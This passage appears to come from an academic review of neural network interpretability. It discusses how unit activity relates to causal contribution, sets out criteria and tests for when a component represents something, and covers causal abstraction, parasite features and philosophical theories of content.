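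Penalising selectivity in the early and intermediate layers from the start of training lowered the network's final accuracy. Penalising it only from the fifth epoch made little difference. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the network is nearly linear at first, so later layers can use class information from earlier ones directly, as a crude shortcut. On this account, many selective units in a trained network are left over from a stage when they were more useful. The result appears to conflict with the gains Leavitt and Morcos got from penalising selectivity throughout training, though the two studies used different networks and datasets.

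Ablation only partly supports the idea that selective channels are leftovers from early training. In two of the three intermediate groups of layers, removing selective channels became less damaging as training went on. But removing random channels did more damage than removing selective ones at every stage, even the earliest, except in the last group, where selective channels were more important throughout.

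### Selective and highly active groups

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, asked whether selectivity had looked unimportant because researchers considered it alone. They studied four classifiers trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101). For each layer and class, they divided the units into four equal groups by the difference between their average activation on that class and on other classes. They then split each group into four by overall activity, giving 16 cells with equal numbers of units.

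The study tested each cell in two ways. The first test trained a linear probe to identify the class from the cell's activations. The second set the whole cell to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers. The study covered 50 classes for AlexNet and eight for each of the other networks.

Averaged over layers, ablating the cell that was both most selective and most active did the most damage in all four networks. Removing that cell from one layer of AlexNet pushed "bookcase" down nearly 300 places, while "junco", a kind of bird, never fell more than 60 places. Few other cells mattered in AlexNet and VGG-16, but several did in the two newer networks.

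The probes, by contrast, did best on units that responded either much more or much less to the class than to other images. Removing the units that responded much less had no effect on the network's ability to recognise the class. Hayne and colleagues conclude that the units probes pick out partly overlap with the causally important ones, which would explain why probes are useful but not reliable.

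Some of this pattern follows from the ablation method. Setting a unit to zero changes the next layer's input by the unit's activation times its outgoing weight. Removing highly active units therefore tends to do more damage, and removing units that are nearly inactive on junco images can do hardly any. A unit that is active for everything except juncos might still contribute, for example by stopping the network from labelling a sparrow as a junco. The experiment could not detect this because it scored each class only on its own images. For the same reason, it shows which groups are important for a class, but not whether they matter less for others.

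### Why the same activity can contribute differently

Even a highly active unit's contribution depends on what later units do with its output. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, illustrate this with 30 sine waves that all feed into one artificial neuron. They calculated each wave's Shapley value at every moment, so its contribution was also a wave.

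If the neuron adds its inputs, each wave's contribution is identical to its activity. If the neuron adds them and doubles the result, each contribution is twice the activity, and the two are still perfectly correlated. If the neuron passes the sum through the function tanh, which squeezes it between −1 and 1, the contributions are distorted, and each depends on the other waves.

Suppose a neuron outputs the tanh of the sum of its two inputs, and the first input is 1. If the second is also 1, the output is tanh(2), or 0.96, and each input contributes half of it, 0.48. If the second is −1, the output is zero, and the inputs contribute 0.76 and −0.76. The first input has the same activity in both cases, but its contribution is more than half again as large in the second because the other input has changed. Someone who recorded only the first input could not calculate its contribution, even if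 they knew exactly how the neuron worked.

### A nearly silent unit in an echo state network

Fakhar and colleagues then studied an *echo state network*, a recurrent network whose internal connections keep their random starting weights. Training changes only the *readout*, the weights that combine the units' activations into an output. Their network had 36 units and learned to continue a chaotic series, in which tiny differences grow until the series follows a completely different course. After training, the network used its own output as input.

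Each unit again received a Shapley value at every time step, this time measuring its contribution to the output signal rather than to prediction accuracy. Unit 32's activation stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, so it looked almost silent on a plot, yet its contribution was large. Across the network, the correlation between a unit's activity and its contribution ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Three units with very similar activity had quite different contributions.

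The readout explains part of this. Apart from a constant, the output is

y(t) = w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + … + w₃₆x₃₆(t)

where xᵢ(t) is a unit's activation and wᵢ its readout weight. A unit with a range of only 0.007 could still move the output by 0.7 if its weight were 100. The unit with the largest weight did vary little in activity and greatly in contribution, while the unit with the smallest weight showed the reverse. Fakhar and colleagues found the same pattern in 50 repetitions with different random seeds.

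The readout alone can change only the size and sign of a unit's contribution relative to its activity. If lesioning a unit left the other units unchanged, its contribution would be wᵢxᵢ(t), its readout weight times its activity, and the correlation between contribution and activity would be 1 or −1. The two differ in shape because the units are connected, so lesioning one also changes the activity of the others.

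Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate the mismatch. Fakhar and colleagues retrained the readout after each lesion to keep the network working, which lets the remaining units take on new roles. The measured contributions therefore depend partly on how the damaged network adapts. The task is also chaotic, so a small lesion can put the network's output out of step with the original. The two signals may then differ greatly at a given moment even if both are plausible continuations, and a unit could be assigned a large contribution because removing it shifts the output in time. Fakhar and colleagues recommend also measuring contributions to prediction accuracy, which would help to distinguish a shift in timing from a loss of predictive ability.

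### Contributions and activations in ResNet-50

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues compared activity with contribution on a much larger scale. Their method, CODEC ("contribution decomposition"), uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each channel of a ResNet-50 adds to the score of the network's top answer. They applied it to 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with ten steps along each path, and summed each channel's contributions over all positions in the image.

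The contributions were *sparser* than the activations in every layer they examined, meaning that fewer channels accounted for most of the total. They measured this with the Hoyer index,

H = (√n − Σ|cᵢ| / √(Σcᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

for n channels with values cᵢ. It is 0 if all the values are the same size and 1 if only one differs from zero. Many channels were thus active on an image without doing much for the answer. One reason is that a channel responds to edges and textures all over an image, including places that have nothing to do with the object.

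Contributions can also be negative, unlike activations after a ReLU. In early layers, a channel that made strong positive contributions to the answer at some positions usually made about equally strong negative ones at others. In later layers, the strengths of a channel's positive and negative contributions were less closely related, and its effect was more often mainly positive or mainly negative.

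Third, Melander and colleagues compared the dimension of contributions and activations. They averaged the values for each class and counted how many independent patterns they needed to account for 95% of the variation. They needed more patterns for contributions than for activations, and more for both in later layers.

Next, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds its input from a few patterns at a time, to find groups of channels that tended to contribute together. They called these groups *modes*. Although the autoencoder was trained without class labels, its modes matched ImageNet classes better than modes derived from activations did, especially in the intermediate layers.

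This comparison favours contributions because each is calculated for the score of the class the network has chosen. For a picture of a panda, the calculation uses the gradient of the "panda" score. The contributions at every layer therefore include information about the chosen class, whatever the channels there respond to. This may also account for some of the higher dimension.

The ablation tests don't have this problem, because they measure changes in the network's answers. For each class, Melander and colleagues took the mode that matched it best and removed the channels with the largest weights in it. They then compared accuracy on the target class with accuracy on a randomly chosen other class. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on the target and left other classes largely unaffected. In *preservation* tests, they kept only the selected channels,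 and the network could then recognise little except the target class. Eliminating a class took fewer channels with modes from contributions than with modes from activations.

These tests measure specialisation as well as importance, since they include the effect on another class. They are also essential because CODEC estimates contributions from gradients rather than measuring effects directly. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, two other methods based on integrated gradients hardly predicted the results of ablating random sets of components. CODEC evidently does better at the narrower task of finding channels that a class depends on.

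Activity was a poor guide to causal contribution in a vision transformer, even though the modes from activations matched the classes better than the modes from contributions did. In the later half of the residual stream, removing the channels selected by activation harmed performance on other classes more than on the target class. Melander and colleagues suggest that these channels carried information about a class while working against it. Each trial used only ten classes with ten images of each, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

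### Input and output features in language models

Researchers who steer a language model by strengthening one of its features usually choose the feature by looking at the words that activate it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested this practice on 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its outgoing weights promote most. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. To get the *output score*, they strengthened the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much this promoted a token on the list.

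Features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the model, input scores were high and output scores near zero, while in the last third the pattern was reversed. A feature in layer 8 that responded to "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues strengthened it greatly, the model repeated "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 but made the model write about hair. Discarding features with output scores below 0.9 roughly doubled the average number of intended tokens in the generated text.

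The "primary" feature did have a causal effect, however. The model continued as if the previous word had been "primary", as expected of a feature that detects that word. The late feature's score of 0 is also unsurprising. A language model predicts the next token, so a feature that promotes "hair" should be active on the word before it, such as "her". In both cases, activity helps reveal the feature's role, but only if one considers where the feature is in the model and what normally follows the words that activate it.

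### When activity is a fair guide

If a unit's activation is zero on an input, setting it to zero changes nothing, so the intact network does not depend on the unit for that input. A unit with a small activation may still matter, because a large outgoing weight can magnify its effect. Even a unit with zero activation may become active and compensate if another part of the network is damaged.

When a unit is active, its activity is most informative about its causal contribution near the output, where few nonlinear steps remain. In the last layers of ResNet-50, removing class-selective channels harmed performance most. In the last convolutional layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, what a unit responded to usually explained which scenes the network recognised less well without it. In earlier layers, the same response can feed many different computations, and in a recurrent network it can also feed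 back to the unit itself. The vision transformer shows that activity does not always reveal causal contribution, even near the output.

Activity is also more informative when combined with the outgoing weights. Multiplying a unit's activation by its outgoing weight gives the size and sign of what it passes to the next layer, without any intervention. This product would have shown the difference between h₁ and h₂, and would correct for the scale of a nearly silent unit in the echo state network. It cannot account for what later layers do with the signal.

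Comparing activity across networks can help find important units. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) examines "Rosetta neurons", which have a counterpart in another model. Matching the small language model Pythia-160M with GPT-2 identified 2,672 of them among 36,864 feed-forward neurons. Setting these neurons to zero made the model much worse at predicting text than removing the same number of other neurons from the same layers, across five random samples. The controls were not matched for activation size, so some of the difference could come from Rosetta neurons being more active. The test also measures importance rather than specialisation, and a neuron that many models develop may well serve many tasks.

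Finally, a unit's activity can be good evidence of what the model is doing even when the unit itself contributes little. The function-word unit in Oskin's language model was redundant, and ablating it changed almost nothing. Oskin argues that its firing is still faithful evidence that the model is using the function-word feature at that point in the text, so a researcher could use the unit to monitor the feature.

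## When a component counts as representing something

Whether the function-word unit in Oskin's language model represents function words depends on what "represent" means. In machine learning, people often call any activation inside a network a representation. The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?*, an essay by 16 neuroscientists, philosophers and others, describes uses of the word that range from a correlation between a neuron and a stimulus to an internal state that can stand in for something absent. It gives the example of a central pattern generator, a neural circuit that can drive walking. The activity of some cells in the circuit may correlate with the position and speed of a leg, yet the circuit could work without representing legs. Philosophers who want representations to explain behaviour therefore usually ask for more than correlation.

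### Information, use and error

A component carries information about a property if knowing its activation makes it easier to predict whether an input has that property. A unit with an activation of 10 on every input carries no information about any property of the input. The next layer may still depend on that constant, so a component can be important without representing anything about the input.

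The network must also use the information. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine copying a language model and adding one neuron, whose activation is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy gives exactly the same outputs as the original model. A probe could read the subject's gender from the neuron perfectly, even though the network never uses that information.

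The last condition is that the component must be able to misrepresent the property. Suppose a classifier relies on a unit to answer "dog", and a photograph of a fox at dusk activates the unit, so the network answers "dog". If the unit represents dogs, its response to the fox is an error, and this error explains the network's mistake. Suppose instead that the unit is said to represent "whatever activates this unit". This claim meets the first two conditions, because the unit carries perfect information about that property and the network uses it. It fails the third because the unit can never misrepresent that property, so the claim can't explain any mistakes. Theories of content differ on why "dog" should be a better description than "dog or fox at dusk".

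### Harding's tests for language models

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, calls these criteria Information, Use and Misrepresentation, and proposes a test for each. In one of the paper's examples, the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To test this explanation, we need to know what it would take for BERT to represent a word's part of speech, and to misrepresent it here.

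Harding divides the network at some layer. The earlier part turns a sentence into a list of activations h, and the later part turns h into an answer. The information that h carries about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate the second term directly for a large network, but a probe's expected loss on new inputs can't be lower than it. Suppose Z is whether the subject is singular or plural, and the two are equally common, so H(Z) is 0.69 nats. If a probe has an expected loss of 0.10 nats, the activations must carry at least 0.59 nats of information about number. A successful probe therefore establishes Information. An unsuccessful one proves little, since a better probe might succeed.

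To test Use, the experimenter reduces this information and checks whether the output gets worse. Zeroing a whole attention head is too crude, because it removes everything the head carried. Harding asks for a change that makes probes for the chosen property less certain while leaving the predictions of other probes roughly the same. The output must also get worse in the expected way. After "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the intervention changes these to 50% each, it has probably removed information about grammatical number that the model was using. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its performance may be worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural.

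The test for Misrepresentation begins with an input that the network gets wrong. The experimenter changes the activations so that the probes' predictions move towards the true label, again leaving other properties alone, and checks whether the output improves. In the example, the predictions for "waltzes" would move from "verb" towards "noun", and BERT should become more likely to accept the sentence. A change that made BERT more likely to accept any sentence would have the same result, so the experimenter should also try it on sentences that really are ungrammatical.

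These tests are harder because researchers don't know how the later layers read the property, so they use a probe as a stand-in for those layers. If the layers read number from a different direction in activation space than the probe does, removing the probe's direction leaves the information they use intact, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it. This may be why removing the direction that best predicted the task signal hardly affected Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks. Harding therefore requires the intervention to work on every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in, which in practice means training several and checking them all.

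An experimenter might also have to hold indefinitely many other properties constant, and some will be so closely correlated with the chosen property that no intervention can separate them completely. For these reasons, Harding treats support for a representational claim as a matter of degree. The three criteria are meant as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, and they always apply relative to a task.

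### Encoding and used encoding in vision models

Neuroscientists often compare an image model with the brain by using the model's activations to predict brain responses. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Representation with a capital 'R'*, argue that good predictions establish only "representation" with a small r, meaning that a system encodes some information. They reserve "Representation" with a capital R for encoded information that the system uses. For example, experimenters can tell from the activity of face-selective neurons whether a person is looking at a house or a chair. If this activity doesn't help the person recognise houses and chairs, it encodes them without Representing them.

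To show that the difference matters in practice, Prince and colleagues predicted the average response of one person's fusiform face area, a face-selective brain region, from a layer of AlexNet. They fitted two regressions. One allowed both positive and negative weights, while the other allowed only positive weights and favoured using few units. Both predicted the responses to 1,000 new images about equally well.

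For each regression, they then lesioned the 1% of the layer's units with the largest weights and measured how much AlexNet's accuracy fell on each of 1,000 categories. The correlation between the two sets of accuracy drops was only 0.149. Several of the categories with the largest drops under the sparse, positive regression, such as "trombone" and "balance beam", had faces in their pictures. Under the other regression, the categories with the largest drops included "container ship" and "pole".

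Two equally good accounts of what a brain region encodes can therefore pick out parts of a model with very different effects. The experiment can't show which account is right about the brain, because all the lesions were in AlexNet. The face-related damage fits what neurologists know about this region, but the evidence for it comes from a few of the most impaired categories. Lesioning whole units is also a weaker test than Harding's, because it doesn't isolate the information about faces from the other information those units carry.

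### Causal abstraction

A network may represent several things at successive steps of a calculation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, therefore begin with a whole algorithm and ask when a network implements it. Their answer is that interventions on the network must have the effects that the algorithm predicts:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

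L is the network and H is the algorithm. The subscript i is an intervention on the network, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. "Run" gives the resulting values of all the variables, and τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate its final state, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it.

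Suppose we think that a network computes (a + b) + c by first computing s = a + b and then adding c, and that one of its hidden states holds s. An *interchange intervention*, which is activation patching used to test a hypothesis like this one, has three steps:

1. Run the network on a "base" input, a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4. The output is 9.
2. Run it on a "source" input, a = 6, b = 1 and c = 5. The output is 12. Record the state that we think holds a + b, which should now stand for 7.
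3. Run the base input again, but replace that state with the recorded one.

In the algorithm, s is now 7 and c is still 4, so the output should be 11. Other hypotheses about the state predict other outputs:

| What the state holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |
| a | 13 |
| b | 7 |
| c | 10 |
| **a + b** | **11** |
| a + c | 14 |
| b + c | 8 |
| a + b + c | 12 |

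An output of 11 rules out the other rows of the table for this pair of inputs. Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs and report how often the network gives the predicted output. However, a state that held a and b separately would also lead to the predicted output in every swap, because replacing both numbers also replaces their sum. To detect this, we could compare the states for 2 + 3 and 1 + 4, which should be the same if the state holds only the sum.

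A state that passes both checks seems to meet all three of Harding's criteria. It carries information about a + b, and the output depends on that information. In the third step, the state stands for 7 when the true sum is 5, so it misrepresents the sum, and the output is too high by 2.

Geiger and colleagues make the same point about a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike in one respect, that the pictures match in both pairs or differ in both. One algorithm for this task determines whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. The part of a network that corresponds to the algorithm's variable for "the second pair matches" gets its content from that variable.

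A component that represents something may consist of several units. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, one hidden unit computes ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and another computes ReLU(x₄ − x₃), where x₃ and x₄ stand for the pictures in the second pair. Both units are zero only if the pictures match. Neither unit alone is enough to represent sameness, because each is also zero for some pairs that don't match.

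In a network trained on this task, researchers had earlier failed to match the algorithm's variables to sets of neurons, but succeeded after rotating a hidden layer's activation space. *Distributed alignment search* can find such a rotation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) explains that this method learns a subspace in which interchange interventions produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

### Whether the map does the work

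The search keeps adjusting the map until the swaps succeed. Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. Their proof assumes, among other things, that each input puts the layer into a different state, so the state identifies the input, and that for any given output, some state of the layer can produce it. A sufficiently complicated map can then use the states for the base and source inputs to construct a new state that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The network doesn't need to contain the algorithm's intermediate steps, because the map supplies them.

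One reply is that such a map has merely memorised its examples, so it should fail on new ones. In the Mary and John task, Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map succeeded on new sentences with familiar names but did poorly on names that weren't in its training data. Passing a test on new inputs therefore means little unless those inputs differ enough from the training examples.

Geiger and colleagues also emphasise generalisation, but for a different reason. They think a good explanation should help predict what a system will do in new situations. If a child solves the picture task by comparing relations, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A child who fails may have an internal state that represents sameness only for some pictures. They cite a study of language models in which finding an algorithm's variables with only linear maps helped predict the models' answers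 to unfamiliar versions of a task.

However, they don't think the proof is fatal to causal abstraction. Every map of the kind it describes lets an experimenter control the network through the algorithm's variables, which is much of what people want from a causal explanation. They are therefore inclined to accept that the network implements the algorithm in these cases, though they concede that some maps may be too complicated to use and that predicting new behaviour requires stricter limits. But if representations inherit their content from algorithms, and a network implements every algorithm that gives the right answers, then the network has far more representations than anyone would want to attribute to it.

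Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, these matched the Mary and John algorithm well only after the language model had learned the task. But linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer has two units and the output simply copies the second:

u = a + b

v = a + b + c

output = v

Unit u has no outgoing connections, so replacing its activation leaves the output at 9 for the base input. We can also describe the layer with an invertible linear map to two other numbers, s = u and r = v − u. For the base input, s is 5 and r is 4. If we replace s with 7, its value for the source input, keep r at 4 and convert back, u becomes 7 and v becomes 11. The output is then 11, as the algorithm predicts, and the prediction also holds for every other pair of inputs. This works even though the network never uses u, because the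 map lets us take the sum from u and change the output through v.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*, and they found examples in real language models. In Pythia-1B, they learned a map that made the subject's gender control the verb's number, a rule that no competent model of English follows. With this map, "The man next to the counter" led to "is" and "The woman next to the counter" led to "are".

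Their other main example, the carry in addition, is harder to dismiss immediately because researchers had seriously proposed it as a variable. To add 27 and 64, a model might represent that 7 + 4 exceeds 9, so it has to carry a one. The authors took the candidate state from Llama 3.1 8B as it computed 18 + 11, which has no carry, and inserted it into the computation of 27 + 64. If the state represents the carry, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had not found a state that behaved this way, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions did.

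The successful swaps are poor evidence that Llama uses the carry state in those two dimensions. One direction within them separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but a direction at right angles to it changed the answer by 10. In subject-verb agreement, a genuine case, the same direction separated the prompts and changed the output. The experimenters could even use the carry direction to change the answer by amounts other than 10. Removing both dimensions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. Llama may still represent the carry elsewhere or non-linearly, and other components may have compensated for the removal.

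In an earlier debate about a similar case, Makelov and colleagues argued that a swap is illusory if it relies on a direction that has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can lie partly along such a direction, so relying on one isn't necessarily a fault. Sutter, Yao and colleagues instead attribute the problem to linking two directions that are causally unrelated in the model's normal operation. This is a better diagnosis because it also covers directions that the model uses for something else. But they don't fully define "causally unrelated", so researchers still need separate evidence, such as ablations, to tell a parasite from a real variable.

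### Attention heads for time arithmetic

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran several of these tests on the same attention heads. The main example is Qwen2.5-7B answering questions about what time it is some hours before or after a given time. Quirke first looked for heads whose removal harmed the model's answers to these questions more than its answers to questions about ordinary arithmetic, dates and other subjects. Ablating the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct time by 1.875 nats, which reduces its probability by a factor of about 6.5. The largest loss on any other kind of question was 0.486 nats.

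Probes trained on the outputs of Qwen's selected heads identified the kind of question with 77–91% accuracy. Quirke then ablated the leading head and restored its normal activations at some of the tokens. Restoring them throughout the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring them only in the answer repaired 6%.

These results might suggest that later layers use the head's output to determine whether to add or subtract. Quirke tested this by moving the head's activations from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209 nats. But when both prompts required the same operation, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338 nats. The log-probabilities of other answers also rose, including impossible ones. The activations had carried over something general about the source prompt, rather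 than the specific instruction to add.

| Result | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| Ablation mostly harmed time questions | Causal specialisation, but not which information the heads carry |
| Probes identified the kind of question | Information about the kind of question |
| Restoring the prompt activations repaired the damage | When the network needs the head, but not which information it uses |
| Moving the activations did not transfer addition | Use of information about the operation, and whether the head could misrepresent it |

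The transfer failed, so the experiment gives no evidence that later layers take the operation from this head. If it had worked, the head would have signalled addition in a prompt that required subtraction, and the model's wrong answer would have been evidence of misrepresentation. The experiment also doesn't clearly establish Information about the operation, because the probe accuracies measure how well the probes distinguish time questions from other kinds, and Quirke gives no figure for how well this head's activations distinguish addition from subtraction.

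A case from Llama 3 8B comes closer to showing a component that carries the right information but doesn't change the answer when its activations are moved to another prompt. From one head's activations, a probe could tell with 92% accuracy which property of a number a question asked about, such as whether it was odd or prime. Ablating this head and four others harmed performance on such questions far more than on other kinds. Yet moving the five heads' activations between prompts changed only 1.3% of answers. The example is imperfect because the first head mattered mainly in the answer, while this experiment moved activations from the second half of the prompt.

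A failed transfer is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because the subtraction prompt still contains the word "before" and other heads can pass on that information. Quirke checked the general approach by adding a known task direction to Qwen's activations. This raised success from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite task. In a small model trained to add and subtract, a similar intervention overrode the prompt, raising success from 4% to 94%, but only one of three training runs had produced a suitable state. Neither check shows that the method would have detected an instruction to add in Qwen's attention heads.

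Transfer between prompts is a stricter requirement than Harding's test for Use. A head might signal addition in a form that later layers can decode only in combination with the rest of the original prompt. The head would then fail every transfer, but it could still carry the information, contribute it to the answer and sometimes get it wrong. Quirke's result counts against an instruction to add that works across prompts, and against the kind of generality that Geiger and colleagues want from an explanation, but it is compatible with a representation that works only in its original context.

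## Whether causal role settles what a component represents

Quirke's experiments established that certain attention heads mattered for questions about time, but not what the heads represented. It is tempting to think that more experiments on the heads' effects would eventually settle that too. A component's *causal role* is the pattern of its contributions across inputs, outputs and tasks, and a short argument suggests that anyone who knew the whole pattern would also know the content:

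1. Content must help explain behaviour.
2. A component affects behaviour only through its effects further along in the network.
3. So components with the same causal role have the same content.

The conclusion needs a third premise, that content can explain behaviour only by making a difference to what the component does. Even then, the argument would not show that components with different roles have different contents, which anyone hoping to infer a component's content from its effects must also establish.

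### One network, two instruments

Suppose a small network receives a reading x between 0 and 10 from an instrument. Its only hidden unit computes h = ReLU(x − 7), and the output opens a valve by h turns. An engineer installs one copy in a greenhouse, where x comes from a thermometer and the valve lets out hot air. Another copy goes into a pressure chamber, where x comes from a barometer and the valve lets out compressed air. In both places, a reading of 9 makes h equal 2 and opens the valve by two turns, and ablating h keeps the valve shut. No experiment on the network alone can distinguish the copies, yet most people would say that h represents excess heat in the greenhouse and excess pressure in the chamber.

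The reading of 9 is enough to explain why the valve opened by two turns, but to explain why the tomatoes survived a hot afternoon, we have to mention the temperature. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, holds that content is useful in explanations of the second kind, where correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. Shea contrasts this with a rifle. We could give the firing pin a content, but the resulting explanation would match the mechanical one step for step and add nothing. If Shea is right, the first premise is true but the missing premise is false, because success depends on facts outside the network.

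In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, the philosopher Ned Block (1986) similarly divides the meaning of thoughts into *narrow* and *wide* meaning. If two people each think "I am in danger of being run over", their thoughts share a narrow meaning, which explains why both leap aside. The thoughts differ in wide meaning because they are about different people, so one may be true and the other false.

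Block defends *conceptual role semantics*, the theory that a representation's meaning is its role in perception, thought and decision-making. *Semantics, conceptual role* (Block, 1998) distinguishes "short-arm" roles, which stop at the skin, from "long-arm" roles, which extend into the world. For the valve controller, the short-arm role runs from x to the output, so h has the same content in both places. The long-arm role includes the hot air or the compressed air, so the contents differ. A two-factor theory accepts both kinds of content as aspects of meaning. The argument's conclusion is therefore most plausible for long-arm roles, but ablating h measures only its short-arm role.

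Geiger and colleagues derive a component's content from its place in an algorithm, but they assume that the algorithm's inputs and outputs already have contents. For example, h stands for the number of degrees above the limit only if x stands for temperature, and the arithmetic doesn't determine what x stands for.

*Informational* theories get that starting point from correlation, so a state represents whatever causes it or reliably occurs with it. By this standard h represents heat in one place and pressure in the other. But in both places it also correlates with the position of the instrument's needle. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* raises this objection to informational theories in general, since everything in the causal chain that leads to a state seems to qualify as its content. The simplest version of the theory also rules out error, because a unit that responds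 to dogs and to a fox at dusk would represent "dog or fox at dusk".

A third group of theories bases content on history. Suppose the engineer trained the network in the greenhouse, correcting its weights whenever the plants wilted, and then moved it to the chamber. On an informational theory, the content of h changes when the network moves. For the philosopher Ruth Millikan, content depends on *proper function*, which is roughly whatever a thing did that led selection or learning to preserve it. Its definition, she writes, "looks to history rather than merely to present properties or dispositions". So h would still have the function of tracking temperature, and a high reading in a cool chamber would misrepresent the chamber as hot. New training in the chamber could eventually give h a new function.

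Egan rejects the first premise instead. In both places the network computes max(0, x − 7), and its input and output represent the numbers in that calculation, which Egan calls their *mathematical content*. Heat and pressure belong to an "intentional gloss", a description that connects the mechanism with what the researcher set out to explain. Egan (2026), in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, accepts that the same kind of state could have had different content or none. To explain why the tomatoes survived, Egan would combine the calculation with the fact that x follows the temperature in the greenhouse, without adding that anything represents that temperature.

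Shea and Egan agree that the wiring doesn't explain success by itself, but they disagree about whether "represents" adds anything to a description of the wiring and the correlation. One reason to think it does is that it can unify cases. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many conditions. A neural explanation would differ each time, while a single explanation in terms of the squirrel's goal and its representation of space covers every case. Egan could reply that a stable correlation between the squirrel's internal states and the layout of the garden unifies the cases just as well.

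Egan's position requires the calculation to be a fact about the mechanism, independent of any gloss, and Shagrir argues that it isn't always. Some physical systems carry out several computations at once. Suppose a device has two inputs, each at 0, 1 or 2 volts, and outputs 2 if both inputs are 2, 0 if both are 0, and 1 otherwise. If we count 2 as "true" and anything lower as "false", the device computes AND. If we count only 0 as "false", it computes OR. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, points out that if content determines which of these descriptions applies, and content is a gloss, then the computation is partly a gloss too. Facchin (2021), in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, objects that mathematical contents are no more determinate than the ordinary contents Egan wants to keep out of the theory. These are problems for Egan, but they don't make the original argument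 work, because if the wiring doesn't determine whether the device computes AND or OR, it is even less likely to determine what the device represents.

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Andrew Richmond also avoids looking for a special relation between a component and what it represents. Richmond imagines finding an unknown computer on a beach. Treating its voltages as 1s and 0s lets us use logic to model its causal structure, and the test is whether the model fits. Calling a component of a classifier a "dog unit" could be useful in the same way, by summarising its role in the network's processing.

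### What training adds

The second premise holds for a trained network processing a single input, because a component can affect the output only through whatever takes its activation as input. But training helps explain why the later layers respond to that activation as they do. A unit's outgoing weights change in proportion to its activation during training, so the inputs that activated the unit helped determine the effects it has now. The philosopher Fred Dretske made a similar point about animal learning, and Shea extends it to systems in which many representations interact. On this view, what a component correlated with in the past explains its causal role.

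Suppose nearly all the dogs in a set of training photographs are standing on grass, and a unit comes to respond to grass and raise the score for "dog". Later it responds to a photograph of a cow in a meadow, and the classifier labels the photograph "dog". Has the unit made a mistake?

On an informational theory, the unit can correctly represent grass while the later layers wrongly treat grass as a sign of a dog. A short-arm role includes the unit's response to the cow along with all its other responses, and nothing marks that one as an error. Block acknowledges this problem and cites Saul Kripke's example of someone who answers 5 to "57 + 65". The person may have added wrongly, or may use "+" for a different function that gives 5 in this case, and the answer alone doesn't tell us which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) makes a related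 point about malfunction. If a function is just what a part is currently disposed to do, then a part that loses the disposition also loses the function, so it can't be failing to perform it.

On Millikan's theory, what a representation means depends on what had to be true for its *consumer*, the system that uses it, to succeed as it did in the past. In a frog, the consumer is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. This mechanism helped frogs survive when food was there, so the signal that triggers it means "food", even though the frog's eye responds to any small, dark, moving thing. In the classifier, the later layers are the consumer, and they got the right answer when there was a dog in the picture. By the same reasoning, the unit represents dogs, and its response to the cow is an error.

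Critics think this way of assigning content can stray too far from what the system detects. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation makes some of them sensitive to red and fond of it, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. On Millikan's theory, their inner state represents a place free of predators, even if no kimu has ever recognised a predator. The grass unit seems an easier case for Millikan's theory, because training corrected the network according to whether the picture contained a dog.

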